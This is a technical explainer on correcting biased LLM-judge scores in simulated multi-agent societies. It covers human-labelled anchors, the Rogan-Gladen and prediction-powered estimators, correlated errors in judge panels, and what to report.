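A judge may favour a particular style without the leaderboard showing it. Researchers can check for this by having people label some of the transcripts, and they can use the same labels to correct the judge's average scores.

### Building a labelled validation set

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, sets out a procedure for combining a judge's scores with human labels. Adapted to a simulated society with several agents, it looks like this:

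1. Write down what counts as cooperation before anyone reads the transcripts, including awkward cases such as the worker who leaves at noon.
2. Set aside some transcripts for developing the judge's prompt, and keep them out of the final check. A prompt adjusted to the labelled transcripts will fit them better than new ones, so the judge's error will look too small.
3. Draw the transcripts for labelling at random from every scenario and every agent. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition in the comparison and sets a minimum of 15.
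4. Remove the agents' names and have two people label each transcript independently.
5. Compare the judge's verdicts with the labels, for each agent as well as overall.
6. Keep the labelled transcripts as anchors, and rescore them whenever the judge model or its prompt changes.

Removing the names doesn't hide an agent's style, so the labellers may still favour a courteous agent. The written standard has to specify how much courtesy should count.

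Labelled anchors are more useful than unlabelled ones because they show whether a new judge is closer to the human standard, not just whether it differs from the old judge. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a team can replace the judge without collecting new human labels if the new judge scores the existing set. But if the team keeps adjusting the new judge until it matches the anchors, they have become development data and the team needs a fresh set.

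Thirty labels per agent still leave a lot of uncertainty about the judge's error rates for that agent. If the agent cooperates 30% of the time, about 21 of the 30 transcripts will be uncooperative, and a specificity of 0.75 estimated from those 21 has a margin of error of about 0.19.

A judge's raw scores can lead to false findings even when they agree well with the labels. In an example from Arawjo, six language models scored 860 essays by students learning English, and their average scores agreed with those of trained raters at 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' scores differed significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic and slightly underrated another. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of such a false finding was highest when agreement was between about 0.8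 and 0.9, probably because noise can hide a judge's bias, and a judge that agrees closely with people has little noise.

### Inverting the error formula

Solving the formula for the observed cooperation rate to find the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges:

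$$\hat\pi = \frac{p+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

Here $p$ is the observed rate and $\hat\pi$ is the estimate of the true rate. With an observed rate of 46.3%, a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.75, the estimate is $0.213/0.71$, or 30%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the estimator to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. Measured against human labels for 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The correction assumes that these rates hold for all 65,704 pairs, which the paper lists as a limitation.

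Since the two rates are themselves estimates, they add to the uncertainty. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues use is

$$\hat\pi \pm \frac{1.96}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+(1-\hat\pi)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}+\hat\pi^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes that only the judge has scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of uncooperative and cooperative episodes that people have labelled. Suppose that a simulation produces 1,200 episodes and people label 200 of them at random, about 140 uncooperative and 60 cooperative. The estimate for the assumed judge is then 30%, give or take 8.6 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labels for uncooperative episodes narrow the interval most. Letting the judge score a million more episodes would reduce the margin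 only to 7.4 points.

The interval widens as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, because the formula divides by that sum minus 1. With a specificity of 0.34, which Andrade and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Lite on computer tasks, the margin grows to 21 points. At a sum of exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. The judge then accepts the same share of cooperative and uncooperative episodes, so the observed rate contains no information about the true one.

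### When the error differs between agents

Researchers need fewer labels if they estimate one sensitivity and one specificity for all agents, but this is risky if the judge favours some agents' style. Suppose blunt agent A truly cooperates in 40% of episodes and courteous agent B in 30%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.96 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 for A and only 0.60 for B. If people label equal numbers of uncooperative episodes from each agent, the pooled specificity is 0.75.

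| | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True cooperation rate | 40.0% | 30.0% | +10.0 points |
| Judge's observed rate | 44.4% | 56.8% | −12.4 points |
| After the pooled correction | 27.3% | 44.8% | −17.5 points |
| After separate corrections | 40.0% | 30.0% | +10.0 points |

The pooled correction makes the ranking error worse. It assumes the judge has shrunk a real gap between the agents, so it widens the false gap the judge created.

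Fiedler found that a pooled correction can make a judge's comparison of real models less accurate. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 by 0.048, but Mistral Large as judge scored it 0.127 lower. The pooled correction widened that gap to −0.330, with an interval that excluded zero. With Gemma 4 as judge, the correction widened the gap from −0.115 to −0.218. Both judges were much worse at recognising Gemma 3's wrong answers than Qwen's. On mathematics questions, the judges' error rates for the two models didn't clearly differ, yet the pooled correction still turned a practically equal result (+0.003) into a clear deficit for Gemma 3 (−0.089 with Mistral Large).

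Correcting a judge's scores separately for each of two agents takes about twice as many labels, and the results may still be too uncertain to use. For example, Fiedler's separate Rogan-Gladen estimate for biology with Mistral Large was −0.002, with an interval from −0.635 to 0.528.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on a small labelled sample, and subtracts the difference from the judge's average on the rest. For a mean, the estimator that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe is

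$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(J_k-H_k)$$

The first sum covers the $N$ episodes that only the judge has scored. The second covers the $n$ labelled episodes, where $J_k$ is the judge's score and $H_k$ is the human score. For example, a judge gives 1,000 negotiations an average goal score of 7.8. On 100 other negotiations, the judge's scores average 7.7 and human scores average 5.9. The judge scores these labelled episodes 1.8 points too high on average, so the corrected average for the 1,000 is $7.8 - 1.8 = 6.0$.

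The 95% interval is

$$\hat\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{J-H}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_J}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{J-H}$ is the variance of the differences between judge and human scores, and $\sigma^2_J$ is the variance of the judge's scores. A judge that is always about 1.8 points too generous is therefore nearly as useful as an unbiased one. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's scores one of 1.5, the margin is 0.22 points. The 100 human scores alone, with a standard deviation of 2, would give a margin of 0.39.

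A refinement called power tuning lets the data decide how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar H+\lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar J_{\text{labelled}})$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is the ordinary estimator, and with $\lambda=0$ it is the human average, $\bar H$. The next table compares the methods for a true cooperation rate of 30%, with 200 random labels and 1,000 episodes that only the judge has scored. The margins come from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), and the tuned version uses the best value of $\lambda$.

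| Sensitivity and specificity | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | With power tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | ±6.4 points | ±4.6 | ±4.2 | ±3.7 |
| 0.96 and 0.75 | ±6.4 points | ±8.6 | ±6.4 | ±5.1 |
| 0.96 and 0.34 | ±6.4 points | ±21.0 | ±7.7 | ±6.1 |

For the assumed judge in the middle row, averaging the 200 human labels alone gives a better estimate than Rogan-Gladen. Lee and colleagues found the same on real chatbot comparisons, where none of the seven judges they tested made the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to make it more precise.

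The Rogan-Gladen estimator has an advantage when the labels come from a different set of episodes. Suppose people labelled transcripts from an earlier phase, when agents cooperated half the time. The assumed judge's rate for that phase was 60.5%, 10.5 points too high. Subtracting 10.5 points from the new observed rate of 46.3% gives 35.8% instead of 30%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 30%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference needs labels for a random sample of the episodes it corrects.

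With a labelled sample for each agent, the correction can remove an error tied to style even if nobody has noticed the cause. Arawjo constructed an example in which a judge's preference for long texts almost exactly cancelled a true improvement of 1.5 points out of 25, so the raw scores changed by −0.08. With 15 labels for each version, the corrected change was +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. In Fiedler's biology case, a power-tuned correction for each model also put Gemma ahead, but with Mistral Large as judge the corrected lead was 0.149, about three times the true lead.

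### Changing how the judge works

Both corrections adjust averages and leave the individual verdicts as they are. Researchers can also try to improve the verdicts.

**Yes-or-no checklists** give the judge less room to interpret the rubric, so they should reduce the drift in scores when one judge replaces another, as Asgari and colleagues' results suggest. They don't help if a check is badly chosen, and judges applying the same wording may then all agree on the wrong verdict.

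**Quoted evidence** makes verdicts easier to check. If the judge must quote the line behind each verdict, code can confirm that the line is in the transcript, which would catch verdicts based on invented events. But a judge could quote a line accurately and still be wrong, for example if Dan says "I've put my coins in" and then keeps them. The designer could prevent this mistake by accepting quotations only from event statements, as long as the event statement records what Dan did.

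**Several judges** help only if they make different mistakes. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel contains about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one text supports another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, and on a second dataset the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

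More capable judges don't solve this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as similar between leading models from different companies as between three Gemini models. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three.

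These panels judged short texts instead of simulated societies. If judges of a simulation share a preference for courtesy, a panel will reduce the effect of their individual quirks but not of the shared preference.

In **pairwise comparison**, the judge picks the better of two transcripts. This removes errors in the level of the scores and avoids ties at the top of a scale. It does not remove a preference for long or courteous transcripts, and the order in which the judge reads the two can now affect the verdict. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) therefore recommends randomising or balancing the order and reporting how much it affects the verdicts.

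Hossain and colleagues also compared pairwise judging with rating each response before comparing them. On their main dataset, judges using different methods shared as many errors as judges using the same one. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched the human choice in 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. People disagree about such choices too, so not every mismatch is a mistake by the model. Human labels can also correct pairwise verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings, including cases where earlier results determine which models to compare next.

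### Scoring the same episodes twice

Many simulations record enough for a payoff rule to score part of the outcome. In the village with the common chest, code can calculate each villager's payoff from the coins. The judge needs to assess only what the payoff doesn't measure, such as whether Dan broke a promise or bullied a neighbour. The researcher should publish the two scores separately for each agent, because adding them up would require deciding how many coins a broken promise is worth.

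The researcher can also use the recorded coin balances to test the judge, by showing it the dialogue and event statements without the balances and asking "Did this villager pay?" Code then compares each answer with the balances to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each agent, without human labels. If the judge often credits courteous agents with payments they never made, the researcher has good reason to distrust its scores for their sincerity. But a judge that passes this test may still be poor at recognising broken promises, so the judged part of the score needs its own human labels.

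In 1,000 decisions with a true cooperation rate of 30%, the assumed judge would disagree with the balances about 187 times. In about 175 of those cases it would credit a villager who hadn't paid, and in about 12 it would miss a payment. Someone should read these episodes, because the judge isn't necessarily at fault. The component that tracks Alice's money may have misread a vague event statement. For broader questions, such as whether a villager behaved cooperatively, a disagreement may reveal an action the rule doesn't cover. For example, Bob may have kept his coins out of the chest but given them to a hungry neighbour.

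The reader should also check a random sample of episodes where the two scores agree. Both scores depend on the game master's account of events, so one misleading event statement can make both wrong. Labels from only the episodes where the scores disagree can't be used in either correction, because those episodes aren't a random sample and would make the judge look much worse than it is.

### What it costs and what to report

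In a contest with 25 agents, labelling 30 transcripts per agent means labelling 750 transcripts. SOTOPIA's crowdworkers needed 10 to 15 minutes per episode. At that rate, two labellers per transcript would take 250 to 375 hours in total, or 60 to 90 hours if they checked only six finalists. Labelling 30 transcripts per agent in each of 14 scenarios would mean 10,500 transcripts, so organisers have to decide beforehand which comparisons matter most.

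Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels a corrected judge is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N_{\text{total}}}\right)}$$

$n$ is the number of labelled episodes, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of episodes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human scores. The assumed judge has a $\rho^2$ of about 0.43 at a true rate of 30%. Combining its scores with human labels for 200 of 1,200 episodes gives about the same precision as 310 human labels alone. Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.34 would have a $\rho^2$ of only 0.10.

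Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than ten points wide, but the corrected rate there is zero, so the interval can extend only upwards. At a true rate of 30%, the assumed judge's Rogan-Gladen interval with 200 labels is about 17 points wide.

Model calls are cheaper than human labels, but some designs need many more calls than others. With 25 agents and 14 scenarios, scoring one transcript per agent in each scenario takes 350 calls with one judge and 1,050 with a panel of three. Having one judge compare every pair of agents in each scenario, in both orders, takes 8,400. Rescoring all 750 labelled transcripts after a change of judge takes 750 calls and no new human labelling.

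Readers need enough detail to assess the correction as well as the scores. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting template, includes the judge's version, the date of access and the cost of the calls. Arawjo adds the full prompt, how the researchers drew the labelled sample, and the judge's agreement with people in each condition. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* recommends reporting the average error with its sign, which shows whether the judge was lenient or harsh, and the share of scores above several cut-offs. Fiedler recommends stating whether the researchers applied the same correction to every agent and reporting the judge's error rates for each agent. If those rates are poor or differ widely, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.
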